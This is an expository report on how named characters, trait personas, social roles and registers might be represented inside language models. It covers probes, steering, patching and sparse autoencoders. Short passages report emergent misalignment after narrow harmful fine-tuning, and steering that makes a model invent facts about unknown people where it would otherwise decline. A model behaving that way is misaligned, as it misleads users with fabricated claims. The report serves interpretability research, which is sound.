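# How named characters, trait personas, social roles and registers should differ inside a language model, and what has been tested

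## Four kinds of role and the tools for finding them in a model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often ask them to answer in someone else's voice, such as that of a detective from a novel, a stern critic, a teacher or a Victorian letter-writer. Researchers loosely call all of these "roles" or "personas". Internally, the model may do the same kind of thing in each case, or several different things.

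The usual groupings do not help much with that question. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing with language models, groups occupations, ethnic groups and personality types together as "demographic personas" and reserves "character persona" for well-known individuals, real or fictional. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) pools even more, mapping 275 "roles" in a model's internal activity, including an editor, a jester and an egregore (a sort of group spirit from occult writing). This suits its aim of placing the default Assistant, the speaker a chat model presents when nobody assigns another, among all the alternatives. But because such a map mixes jobs with temperaments, it cannot show whether the two take different forms inside the model.

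A finer sorting has four categories. One prompt will stand for each:

- Named character: "You are Sherlock Holmes."
- Trait persona: "You are aloof and analytical."
- Social role: "You are a detective questioning a witness."
- Register: "Answer in formal Victorian prose."

Programmers also use "role" in a separate sense, for the labels "system", "user" and "assistant" that chat software gives the parts of a conversation. These labels only mark where each part of the text came from.

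### Telling the categories apart

A named character is a specific individual, fictional or historical, whom the model may know from its training text. A researcher can test what the name contributes by describing Holmes in detail but calling him "the character", then checking which details go missing, perhaps Baker Street, Watson or the violin. This test applies only to named characters, because the other three kinds of prompt don't contain a name.

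Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, ran a version of this test. They replaced each character's name with an anonymous placeholder, left the rest of the profile unchanged, and restored the names before scoring. On a Chinese benchmark that scores replies from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 3.25 to 3.23, while Llama 3.1 405B's did not fall. Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. These losses are small, but the experiment may well understate the effect of a name, because the profiles still named other characters. Harry Potter's profile mentioned Ron and Hermione, so a model that knows the books could easily identify him.

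A trait persona is a speaker defined only by dispositions. A request for one should still make sense when the person and the job change, since a nurse, a duke and Sherlock Holmes can all be aloof. Traits, unlike jobs, also come in degrees, so it makes sense to ask a model to be "slightly aloof" but not "slightly a judge". Formality does too, but rewording a reply can separate a trait from a register. An aloof reply put into slang is still aloof, though its register has changed.

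Social roles have a literature of their own. Sarbin and Turner, in *Role*, an encyclopedia entry on the psychology and sociology of the subject, define a role as the behaviour people expect from whoever occupies a position, and add that different individuals can recognisably play it. So the test is to change the occupant. When a detective retires, a successor takes over the same duties, whereas nobody succeeds to being Sherlock Holmes. (An actor can take the part, and the entry does count Hamlet as a role. What the actor has to know, though, is the history of one man.)

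Roles are harder to distinguish from traits. Sarbin and Turner point out that people state what they expect of a role either as actions, such as calling the roll, or as adjectives, such as warm or cautious. A role stated in adjectives looks very like a trait persona, but it still carries duties. A detective who asks a witness nothing is doing the job badly, whereas an aloof person who asks nothing hasn't failed in any duty.

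Social roles can be further divided into positional and relational roles. A positional role rests on a place in society, such as judge or central banker, while a relational role rests on a tie to another party, the counterpart, as a teacher's does to a pupil. An experimenter can tell which kind a prompt sets up by keeping the speaker the same and changing the counterpart. If the right reply changes a good deal, the role is relational. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) makes nearly the same distinction, sorting 162 roles into 112 occupations and 50 interpersonal roles such as mother and friend. The paper also uses separate prompts for the speaker ("You are a lawyer") and the listener ("You are talking to a fireman"), so an experimenter can vary one while keeping the other fixed.

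Zheng and colleagues give "teacher" as an example of an occupation, but a teacher also has to deal with pupils, parents, other teachers and the principal, and each calls for something different. The noun can therefore name either a position or a role toward a counterpart, depending mostly on the prompt. "You are a detective" is positional. Adding "questioning a witness" supplies a counterpart, and replacing the witness with a chief constable would change what the detective ought to say. According to Sarbin and Turner, some theorists treat every role as a way of coping with somebody else's. If they are right, the two kinds differ only in degree, but an experiment can still measure how much a reply depends on the counterpart. Named characters have counterparts too. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (2024), another survey of role-playing, notes that Harry Potter's relationship with Ron is very different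 from his relationship with Voldemort.

A register is a variety of language suited to a situation. Very few registers have their own vocabulary. Biber and Conrad stress in *Register, Genre, and Style* that registers differ in how often they use the same features. Conversation has more pronouns and fewer nouns than news reports, though both have plenty of each. Rewording a reply while keeping its content tests for a register. If Holmes delivers his deduction as a text message, the formal prose is gone, but he is still Holmes and still questioning a witness. Wording is only a clue to the speaker. Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015) explain in *Computational Sociolinguistics* that people choose language to signal an identity, but can also choose language that others wouldn't expect from them.

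"Formal Victorian prose" is an impure example of a register. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, separate dialect (who is speaking), register (in what context) and period (when). In their scheme, "formal" is a register and "Victorian" is a period. A single writer's habits are a separate category, which *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) calls style, so Holmes's own turns of phrase belong with the character Holmes. Linguists do not agree on these terms. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) reports no consensus on how genre differs from register, and observes that a formal register can appear in a sonnet as easily as in academic prose. The prompt is still worth keeping because people type prompts like it, but an experiment that used it would also need a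 prompt asking for formal modern prose.

### Why the reply is not enough

Suppose a witness has described the night before, and the model answers: "You retired at ten, you tell me. Yet the candle has burned to its socket and your boots are wet. Pray, where did you walk last night?"

A reader who saw only this reply could not tell which of the four prompts had produced it. Holmes might say exactly this, and so might any cold, analytical person. A detective questioning a witness would have to ask something similar, and the words "retired", "yet" and "pray" are enough for the reply to pass as formal Victorian prose.

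Scores for staying in character have the same weakness. When Peng and Chen added a four-letter personality type to the anonymous profiles, GPT-4o's score for character consistency rose from 2.80 to as much as 2.98, with the name still hidden. The score measures how closely a reply resembles the character, not whether the model recalled an individual or assembled one from adjectives. It is also possible that all four prompts act on the model in the same way, each raising the odds of "pray" and of a pointed question. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look at what happens between the prompt and the reply.

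### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, a layer draws on that token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

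Activations are the vectors a model computes between its input and output, one for each token at each layer. Any claim about where a model represents something therefore needs to specify the token and the layer. The activation at the end of "Sherlock Holmes" in an early layer could carry quite different information from the activation at the start of the reply in a late layer. A direction is a line in the space of these vectors along which some property varies.

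### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, they might collect activations from several hundred aloof replies and several hundred warm ones, fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups, and test it on replies they didn't use for training.

Probes can detect differences between models that behave alike. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then applied them at the last token of new statements. They compared versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had been further trained in different ways. One had absorbed the outlook of a historical figure. Another showed emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after training on narrow harmful examples.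 These two versions behaved much alike. When challenged, the historical version stood by its false claims 62% of the time and the misaligned one 56%. When asked a further question whose answer depended on such a claim, they reasoned from the claim 70% and 82% of the time, respectively. The probe results differed more. On a scale where the average false statement sits at 0 and the average true one at 1, false claims moved up by 0.12 in the historical version and by 0.28 in the misaligned one, more than twice as far. The comparison is rough because the claims were not the same in the two cases.

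A successful probe shows that information can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that works by detecting how common a word is. To test whether the model uses the information, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into components and deleted some of them. Deleting components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output much more than deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe. A failed probe, in turn, doesn't show that the information is absent. Most probes are linear, meaning that they only compute weighted sums of activations, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that information can be present in a form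 no linear probe will find.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that a flexible probe can learn the task by itself, and that even networks with random weights support high scores. A probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with a floor, which is how well someone could predict the property from simple inputs, such as the wording, without the model's activations. Three of the four prompts begin "You are" and the register prompt begins "Answer in", so a program that saw only the first word could pick out the register every time. The phrasing may also have its own effect on the model. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that "You are a Hispanic woman" and "Think of a Hispanic woman" lead a model to different portrayals. A fair comparison would use the same set of phrasings for all four categories.

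Difference of means is a simpler way to find a direction, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes it as widely used. Researchers average the activations from one set of texts, average those from another, and subtract. Imagine a model whose activations have just two numbers. Three aloof replies give (4, 3), (5, 2) and (6, 4), with an average of (5, 3). Three warm replies give (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, 1). The difference, and so the direction from warm to aloof, is

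d = (5, 3) − (2, 1) = (3, 2).

A new activation's score along this direction is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in d. The aloof average scores 3×5 + 2×3 = 21 and the warm average scores 8, so the halfway point is 14.5. A new reply at (2, 2) scores 10, which is below the halfway point and so on the warm side.

Suppose the second number tracks formality. The aloof replies were also more formal, averaging 3 against 1, so the "aloofness" direction has formality mixed into it. Difference of means measures how two sets of texts differ on average, but it can't show which of their differences the resulting direction reflects. This is a serious limitation here, because subtracting the default Assistant's activations from those for "You are Sherlock Holmes" may give a direction that combines Holmes's identity with his coldness, profession and diction.

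Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activations while the model is writing, so that x becomes x + αd, where α sets the strength and the sign. In the example, α = 0.5 moves (2, 2) to (3.5, 3), which scores 16.5 and crosses to the aloof side. With α = −1 the result is (−1, 0), which is warmer than any of the warm replies. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this method on a real model at layer 40, after scaling the direction to length one, and includes a run at α = 0 as a control. The earliest version that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another and adds the result at one token. A later version averages over many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every token.

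If steering changes behaviour, the push caused the change, which a probe cannot show. But the model may not make the same move when left alone. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared the size of one kind of steering vector with the changes that ordinary prompts produce at the same place. In a Qwen model, the vector had a length of 210.8 and the typical natural change was 2.74, a ratio of about 77. In a Llama model, the ratio was about 26. At such sizes, the vector's direction may hardly matter. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task had at least as much effect as the right one (0.67 against 0.54 on a normalised scale). In Llama, the wrong vector had almost no effect, against 0.82 for the right one. A steering result therefore needs a comparison with other directions of equal length.

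Sparse autoencoders can be used without deciding beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. If each activation had two numbers, it might learn five directions and describe each activation as a sum of one or two of them. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes the hope that sparse features separate the underlying factors more cleanly, so that coldness and formality would be two features where difference of means gave a blend. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses the method to compare the default Assistant with assigned personas and with characters in stories.

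Features can reveal properties that no one thought to test for, but they do not prove that the model works in those units. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that features do not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading properties, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* finds no clear advantage in steering either.

Patching replaces activations from one run of a model with activations from another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "You are Sherlock Holmes" and again on "You are Edmund Tarrow", an invented name. The researcher copies the activation at the end of "Holmes" into the second run, at the end of "Tarrow", and asks for the speaker's address. If the model answers Baker Street, the copied activation carried enough information about Holmes to produce that answer. Because the patch comes from a real run, it avoids the oversized changes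 to activations that steering can make.

Patching cannot show how the later layers turn the activation into an answer. A patch that changes nothing also proves little, since the same information may travel by other paths. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, patching the target activation through all the later layers selected the target answer on every prompt in both models, but patching it at a single layer had almost no effect.

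## What each category predicts, and what would refute it

If the four kinds of prompt work differently inside a model, each should produce a pattern of activations, and of responses to intervention, that the others don't. A testable prediction has to specify what that pattern depends on, where to look for it, which intervention should remove it and what result would count against the prediction.

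### The four predictions

A named character's signature should depend on the name. "You are Sherlock Holmes" should trigger entity recall, in which the model recognises a name and retrieves stored facts about it. An invented name such as Edmund Tarrow should not, because the model has no stored facts about him. This difference should appear at the name itself, starting in the early layers. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, found that information about which entity a name refers to lies in a low-dimensional subspace in those layers (a few directions out of thousands). The model may retrieve the facts themselves in later layers. *Before the Word* (2026) describes earlier work on two-step questions, in which models identified an unstated intermediate entity in early layers and took the second step in late ones.

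Replacing Holmes's name with an invented one, or patching Tarrow's activations over Holmes's, should remove the signature along with details such as Baker Street and Watson. If the pattern is just as strong for Tarrow, the prediction fails, because the pattern doesn't come from stored knowledge of Holmes. The invented name should have the same number of tokens as the real one, since token count alone can help distinguish famous names from invented ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish models on famous and invented names of roughly matched length, and token count still separated the two groups of athletes' names with a score of 0.681, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rest of the prompt also mustn't reveal the character's identity, as the profiles in Peng and Chen's experiment could. We shouldn't expect the model to adopt Holmes's beliefs as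 its own, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that models playing historical figures mostly kept their own representation of what is true.

A trait persona's signature should depend on the disposition, whoever the speaker is. An aloofness direction computed from the replies of dukes and nurses should also separate aloof sailors from warm ones, and a "slightly aloof" persona should score between the two. Because a trait affects the whole reply, researchers usually average activations over all its tokens. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, did this at layer 20 of a Qwen model for 385 scales, such as joyful to miserable. They then applied the directions to quotations from 256 held-out characters, and the resulting profiles agreed with human ratings. Character names helped but weren't essential. On 220 of the scales, the model's pattern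 of which traits go together correlated with the human pattern at 0.775 when the prompts named characters and 0.635 when they gave only the trait.

Subtracting the aloofness direction should make every speaker warmer without changing what they know. The prediction fails if the direction works only for the speakers it was derived from, or if replies jump from warm to aloof with nothing in between. Differences in topic could make the test appear to succeed, so *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) contrasts high-trait and low-trait replies to the same situation, then intervenes to raise and lower the trait in a separate set of situations.

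A relational role's signature should depend on both parties together. If a detective questions a chief constable instead of a witness, the activations are bound to change, because the model has read different words. The prediction has to ask for more than that. Let a(s, c) be the average activation at the start of the reply for speaker s and counterpart c. If the model handles the two parties independently, a new counterpart has the same effect whoever is speaking:

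a(detective, constable) − a(detective, witness) = a(journalist, constable) − a(journalist, witness)

The relational signature is the difference between the two sides. It can appear only after the model has read about both parties. Patching the constable's activations over the witness's should make an interrogation read more like a report to a superior. If the two sides are equal, the model is representing the speaker and listener separately, and relational roles don't need their own category. Odd word pairs could also produce a small difference, so the signature should be larger for pairs with a social tie than for pairs without one.

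Positional roles allow only a weaker prediction. The signature of "judge" should persist when someone else holds the role and when the counterpart changes, in most cases, but so should a trait's signature. Unlike a trait's, the role's signature should also include knowledge of the duties and the institution.

A register's signature should survive a change of speaker and topic. Formal prose about a murder and formal prose about a broken boiler should score alike, whether the model writes as Holmes or as no particular character. Since registers differ in how often they use common linguistic features, the signature should be spread across the text. It should also appear when the model reads formal prose, and rewording a reply in slang should remove it. The prediction is wrong if a direction learned from formal detective talk fails on formal prose about boilers, or still scores a reply as formal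 after the rewording. The rewording test is needed to tell registers from traits, whose signatures should also survive changes of speaker and topic.

No single paper appears to state all four predictions, so this report assembles them from research on factual recall, personality, social roles and style, which are mostly studied separately. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) comes closest. It proposes why traits should respond to steering and famous individuals should not. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) varies all three kinds of instruction together, but it studies only what the model writes. GPT-5.2 produced 1,080 dialogues in each of two languages, combining six personality settings, three roles and three styles, and a second model rated the personality expressed in them. In English, with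 no style specified, role accounted for about 42% of the variation in openness and the personality instruction for about 25%, while the personality instruction accounted for 93% of the variation in neuroticism. The design can't separate the effect of a role from the effect of the conversation partner, because a salesperson always faced a customer and vice versa. The styles, "emotional" and "rational", are also closer to traits than to registers.

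### The argument for expecting differences

The case for four signatures rests on three premises.

1. The four kinds of prompt correspond to different patterns in the training text. "Sherlock Holmes" turns up near "Baker Street" far more than other names do. "Aloof" describes thousands of people who share few facts. What a detective says varies with who is listening, and formal prose keeps its habits across subjects.
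2. Different patterns in the training text lead a model to develop different mechanisms.
3. Different mechanisms leave traces that existing tools can tell apart.

The first premise is fairly safe to assume, although the patterns overlap because much of the training text about Holmes also describes an aloof man. The second premise is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested versions of it.

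The clearest support comes from very small networks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the design behind large language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. One rule from a fixed set generated each sequence, giving the odds of every next symbol based on the current one. When the set was small, the network memorised the rules, identified which one had produced the sequence and used its stored odds. When the set was large, the network instead found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counted what had followed. The researchers traced the connections responsible and found different circuits for the two strategies, although only the variety of the training data had changed.

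This seems similar to the difference between recalling Holmes and assembling a stranger from a description, but variety alone didn't determine which method the network used. At intermediate numbers of rules, the network first learned to count, then switched to memorising later in training. A simplified version of the memorising circuit could also learn to generalise under some conditions, so the same ability can come from different mechanisms.

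Evidence from larger models concerns facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital. For each relation, they tested whether one linear formula could replace the model's own computation, and whether using that formula to edit the subject's activation changed the answer as intended. The success of these edits correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together in training (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a linear form appeared consistently once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training.

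So the statistics of the text seem to affect the form a representation takes. This complicates the character prediction, since a model might represent facts about Holmes differently from facts about a minor character in a forgotten novel merely because Holmes is more famous. A fair test would include characters of varying fame.

Some findings point the other way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses published work on emergent misalignment in which models trained on different narrow datasets converged on nearly the same internal direction. However, all of those models started from the same released model, so the training may have strengthened something already there. This makes the result weaker evidence about how the original mechanisms formed. The models could also share a direction without sharing a mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models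 Share a Circuit?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such models rely on the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out a hypothesis that rivals the whole four-way scheme. It holds that persona directions together form one space, in which a combination of positions along many directions specifies a speaker's general disposition. Holmes would then be a point in that space, very cold, very analytical and fairly formal. He would differ from an anonymous aloof detective only in his position and in any facts the model looks up about him. The character prediction tests for that second difference. How the prompt introduces Holmes may also matter, since *Many Are My Names* found that assigned personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, which characters in generated stories lacked.

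### Steerable directions do not single out traits

A serious objection to the third premise is that having a direction does not show that something is a trait. Difference of means yields a direction for any two sets of texts whose averages differ, and in practice they always do. Subtracting Tarrow's average from Holmes's gives a direction, and so would subtracting the average of replies written on a Wednesday from the average of replies written on a Tuesday. *The Assistant Axis* computed vectors for all of its mixed roles with methods similar to those used for traits, and *The Granularity Axis* (2026) presents a direction for social roles that runs from micro to macro.

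A defender could reply that only trait directions steer well. Bas and Novak offer some evidence for this. They applied one difference-of-means method to 50 behaviours at layer 15 of a Llama model, and a second model scored the results out of 100. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for ordinary prompting, but only 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie, where prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply biographical facts that aren't already active.

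The large gap for public figures fits the character prediction. But the experiment steered only at layer 15, which may be too late if recall starts at the name in early layers. The evidence that traits are special is weaker. When Bas and Novak varied steering strength, expression peaked highest for archetypes such as pirates and surface features such as punctuation, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. In the comparison with prompting, however, personality traits scored 90.8 and archetypes 67.1, so the ranking of traits seems to depend on the test. Even for traits, expression rose with steering strength only up to a point and then declined, so the prediction that traits vary by degree should apply only to modest steering.

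Successful steering also leaves open which direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument. For a small push, the change in the output is approximately αJv, where v is the steering vector, α its strength and J a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. If some other vector w has no effect on the output, so that Jw = 0, then

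J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and v + w steers exactly as v does. Suppose that activations have two numbers and that the output depends only on their sum. The vector (3, 2) raises the sum by 5. Adding (1, −1), which leaves the sum alone, gives (4, 1), which also raises it by 5. So does (0, 5), although it points in quite a different direction. No amount of watching the output could reveal which of these the model normally uses.

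The experiments cover five properties, including agreeableness, a trait, and formality, a register. In two models, adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector changed the output by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the researchers treat anything under 0.2 as negligible. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, even when they pointed in very different directions. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that do almost nothing will also have similar effects. Still, the results don't distinguish the trait from the register.

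A vector can steer towards something other than its intended target, such as an answer's letter instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. With the original letters, steering moved the model's preference towards the intended answer by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. When they gave every meaning a new letter without changing the vector, steering still moved the preference towards the old letter by 3.00, and moved it slightly away from the intended meaning (−0.33). On another dataset, steering followed the meaning instead of the letter.

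Even so, steering isn't arbitrary. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with controls made from the same examples with shuffled labels. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while the shuffled vectors and random vectors of equal length had effects near zero. So a contrast between aloof and warm replies captures something that a meaningless contrast would not. Random vectors alone are a weak control because, as *SteerCheck* (2026) points out, nearly all of them are close to perpendicular to the vector under test in a space with so many dimensions. One random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) still lowered the main measure by 6.58 percentage points, though the intended direction moved it by much more. Good controls can establish that a direction is specific to its contrast, but they may not distinguish the categories, since all of them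 might pass.

### What a double dissociation adds

Better evidence would come from checking what an intervention leaves unchanged. In a double dissociation, one intervention impairs the first ability but not the second, and another does the reverse. Neuroscientists have long used double dissociations to argue that two abilities rely on separable mechanisms in the brain.

Suppose a prompt specifies a named character, a trait, a social role and a register: "You are Sherlock Holmes, an aloof detective questioning a witness. Answer in formal Victorian prose." Researchers then intervene on one part at a time. The numbers below are invented and give the percentage of replies that pass each check.

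| Intervention (invented data) | Correct facts about Holmes | Aloof | Suits a witness | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Patch in an invented name | 15 | 74 | 82 | 87 |
| Subtract the aloofness direction | 86 | 20 | 80 | 84 |
| Patch in a chief constable | 88 | 77 | 25 | 88 |
| Subtract the formality direction | 87 | 72 | 83 | 15 |

An ordinary steering study would report only the big drops (15, 20, 25 and 15). These show that each intervention works, but that would also be true if all four acted on one general "persona" mechanism. The other numbers provide the evidence for separate mechanisms. Patching in an invented name removes the facts but leaves aloofness at 74, while subtracting aloofness leaves the facts at 86. Together, these two rows are a double dissociation between character and trait.

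One row alone would be much less convincing. If the new name removed the facts but left the aloofness, biographical recall might just be easier to disrupt. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports only a single dissociation of this kind. Removing single units from a small network consistently harmed its sublexical processing, which deals with the parts of words, more than its processing of whole words, and no unit gave the opposite pattern.

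A double dissociation does not prove that a model has separate parts. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) cite 1993 work in which graded damage to a network without separate modules produced crossed deficits. They also warn that deleting part of a model can put it into states unlike any it met in training. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), the dissociation is between the lengths and angles of the same vectors. Changing the lengths cut accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing the angles, but changing the angles damaged general prediction much more. The paper interprets this as partial separation, which seems about right, since length and angle are not separate locations in a model.

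Failing to find a dissociation can also mislead. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) removed the neurons that seemed most specialised for each of two tasks from one set of small networks and found no double dissociation (a score of 0.00). When they removed combinations of neurons, the score rose to as much as 0.47. Roll and colleagues found that removing components from a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. Refuting any of the four predictions would therefore require testing more than individual neurons and single layers.

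Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models, which is similar to separating register from content. On their measure, the grammar subspace was far better at picking out sentences with matching grammar when it could combine neurons (0.94) than when it had to use them individually (0.33). The paper describes this as dissociation under ablation, but for language models the researchers tested only retrieval, by checking which sentences lay close together in each subspace. They did not delete a subspace to see what the model could no longer do, so the causal part of the claim remains untested for language.

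### Placing a probe's score between a floor and a ceiling

Interventions are laborious, so much of the evidence will come from probes. A probe has to beat its floor, and in *How High Is 0.6?* Pranjal Garg adds a ceiling, which is how well anyone could predict the property from everything the model received. Garg calls the gap between floor and ceiling the headroom, and measures how much of it the probe recovers:

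U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.4, a ceiling of 0.8 and a probe score of 0.6,

U = (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

so the probe recovers half of what there was to find beyond the wording. With a floor of 0.6, the same score would give U = 0, and the probe would have shown nothing that the wording didn't. U can also be negative. Garg rechecked a well-known probe that reads the state of an Othello board from a model trained on the game's moves. The probe was 74% accurate, but simply knowing which player had placed each disc, and ignoring all the flips, gave 80%. With a ceiling of 100%, U is −0.30. Published probes for the attributes of a model's user fared little better, scoring about the same as a classifier that saw only the text.

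Testing on new material can greatly lower the text-only floor. Garg trained a text-only classifier on true and false statements about which number is larger, then tested it on statements about Spanish translations. It scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while published probes that read the model's activations scored 0.97, which gives a U of 0.94. The same approach suits the trait prediction. A probe trained on aloof dukes and tested on aloof sailors gets less help from vocabulary, so a high score is stronger evidence for the prediction.

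An estimated ceiling that is too low inflates U, and even a U of 1 wouldn't show that the model uses the information. U also depends on what counts as a simple input, so Garg recommends fixing that choice before looking at any scores. For a named character, the prompt contains the name, so a probe for "Is this Holmes?" has no headroom. There is plenty of headroom when probing for something the prompt leaves out, such as the speaker's address. A register such as formality consists of wording, so a classifier given only the words may come close to the ceiling, leaving a probe almost nothing to add. Most of the evidence about registers will therefore have to come from interventions.

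## Named characters and the recall of stored knowledge

The prompt "You are Sherlock Holmes" may trigger entity recall. Researchers have closely studied how entity recall works inside language models, but nearly always by asking a model about someone rather than asking it to speak as that person.

### From a name to a fact

Suppose a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives on" and continues with "Baker Street". The name might reach the model as three tokens, "Sher", "lock" and "Holmes". At first, the vector at "Holmes" would suit anyone with that surname. Recall then goes roughly like this:

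1. In early layers, attention heads copy information from the first parts of the name to its last token. The vector at "Holmes" now stands for Sherlock Holmes in particular.
2. At that same token, the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately) add facts the model learned in training, such as his profession and address.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the end of the prompt look back to "Holmes", pick out the fact that fits "lives on" and copy it forward. This raises the probability of "Baker".

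*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traces this account to several earlier papers. Meng and colleagues (2022) showed that early feed-forward blocks matter for processing an entity, Nanda and colleagues (2023) described how the model combines the tokens of a name, and Geva and colleagues (2023) identified attention heads that extract the requested fact.

Ferrando and colleagues then looked for the same steps in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They ran each model on a name it could recall facts about and on one it couldn't, patched activations from the first run into the second, and measured how much this restored the first run's prediction. Early attention heads merged the name into its last token, and later heads moved facts from there to the end of the prompt. The pattern held for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

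### Recognising a name

Before a model can recall anything about a name, it needs some way of registering whether it has stored information about that name. Ferrando and colleagues prompted the Gemma models for facts about thousands of subjects of those four types. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then searched for sparse autoencoder features that separated the two groups at the last token of the name.

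They found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. "12 Angry Men" and "Michael Jordan" activated the first, while "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. In the smaller Gemma model, such features separated known from unknown names increasingly well up to about layer 9, then levelled off.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but it invented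 an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened.

The features also affected the third step of recall. Heads that extract facts attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that attention even when the name was famous, which helps explain how a failure to recognise a name could block recall. The researchers steered heavily, at about twice the typical length of the activations, but they compared the results with those from random features at the same strength. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

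The "known" feature would make a good first check for role-play. It should be active on "Sherlock Holmes" and inactive on "Edmund Tarrow", because it indicates whether the model has facts about somebody. But it would presumably be just as active on "Napoleon", so it can't identify a named character by itself.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a related mechanism. When it replies as the Assistant, features that promote declining to answer are active by default, and features for known names, such as "Michael Jordan", suppress them. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't suppress them. Strengthening the features for known answers made Haiku assign Batkin a seemingly random sport. In the reverse test, activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Haiku decline a question about Jordan.

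A model can also recognise a name without recalling the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. It had apparently recognised his name, and that was enough to weaken its default refusal.

Fluent role-play is hard to interpret because the model may be guessing rather than recalling. When Haiku continued a text without the Assistant format, it guessed that Batkin played pickleball. A model playing Edmund Tarrow would probably guess too, since a believable character would know where he lives. A confident first-person answer is therefore a sign of recall only if the researcher can check it against something the model could have learned in training.

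### Neurons for particular people

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model identifies who a name refers to by searching for neurons that each respond to a single entity. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. A neuron in a language model is one unit of a feed-forward block. It detects a pattern in the activation and adds its own vector in response.

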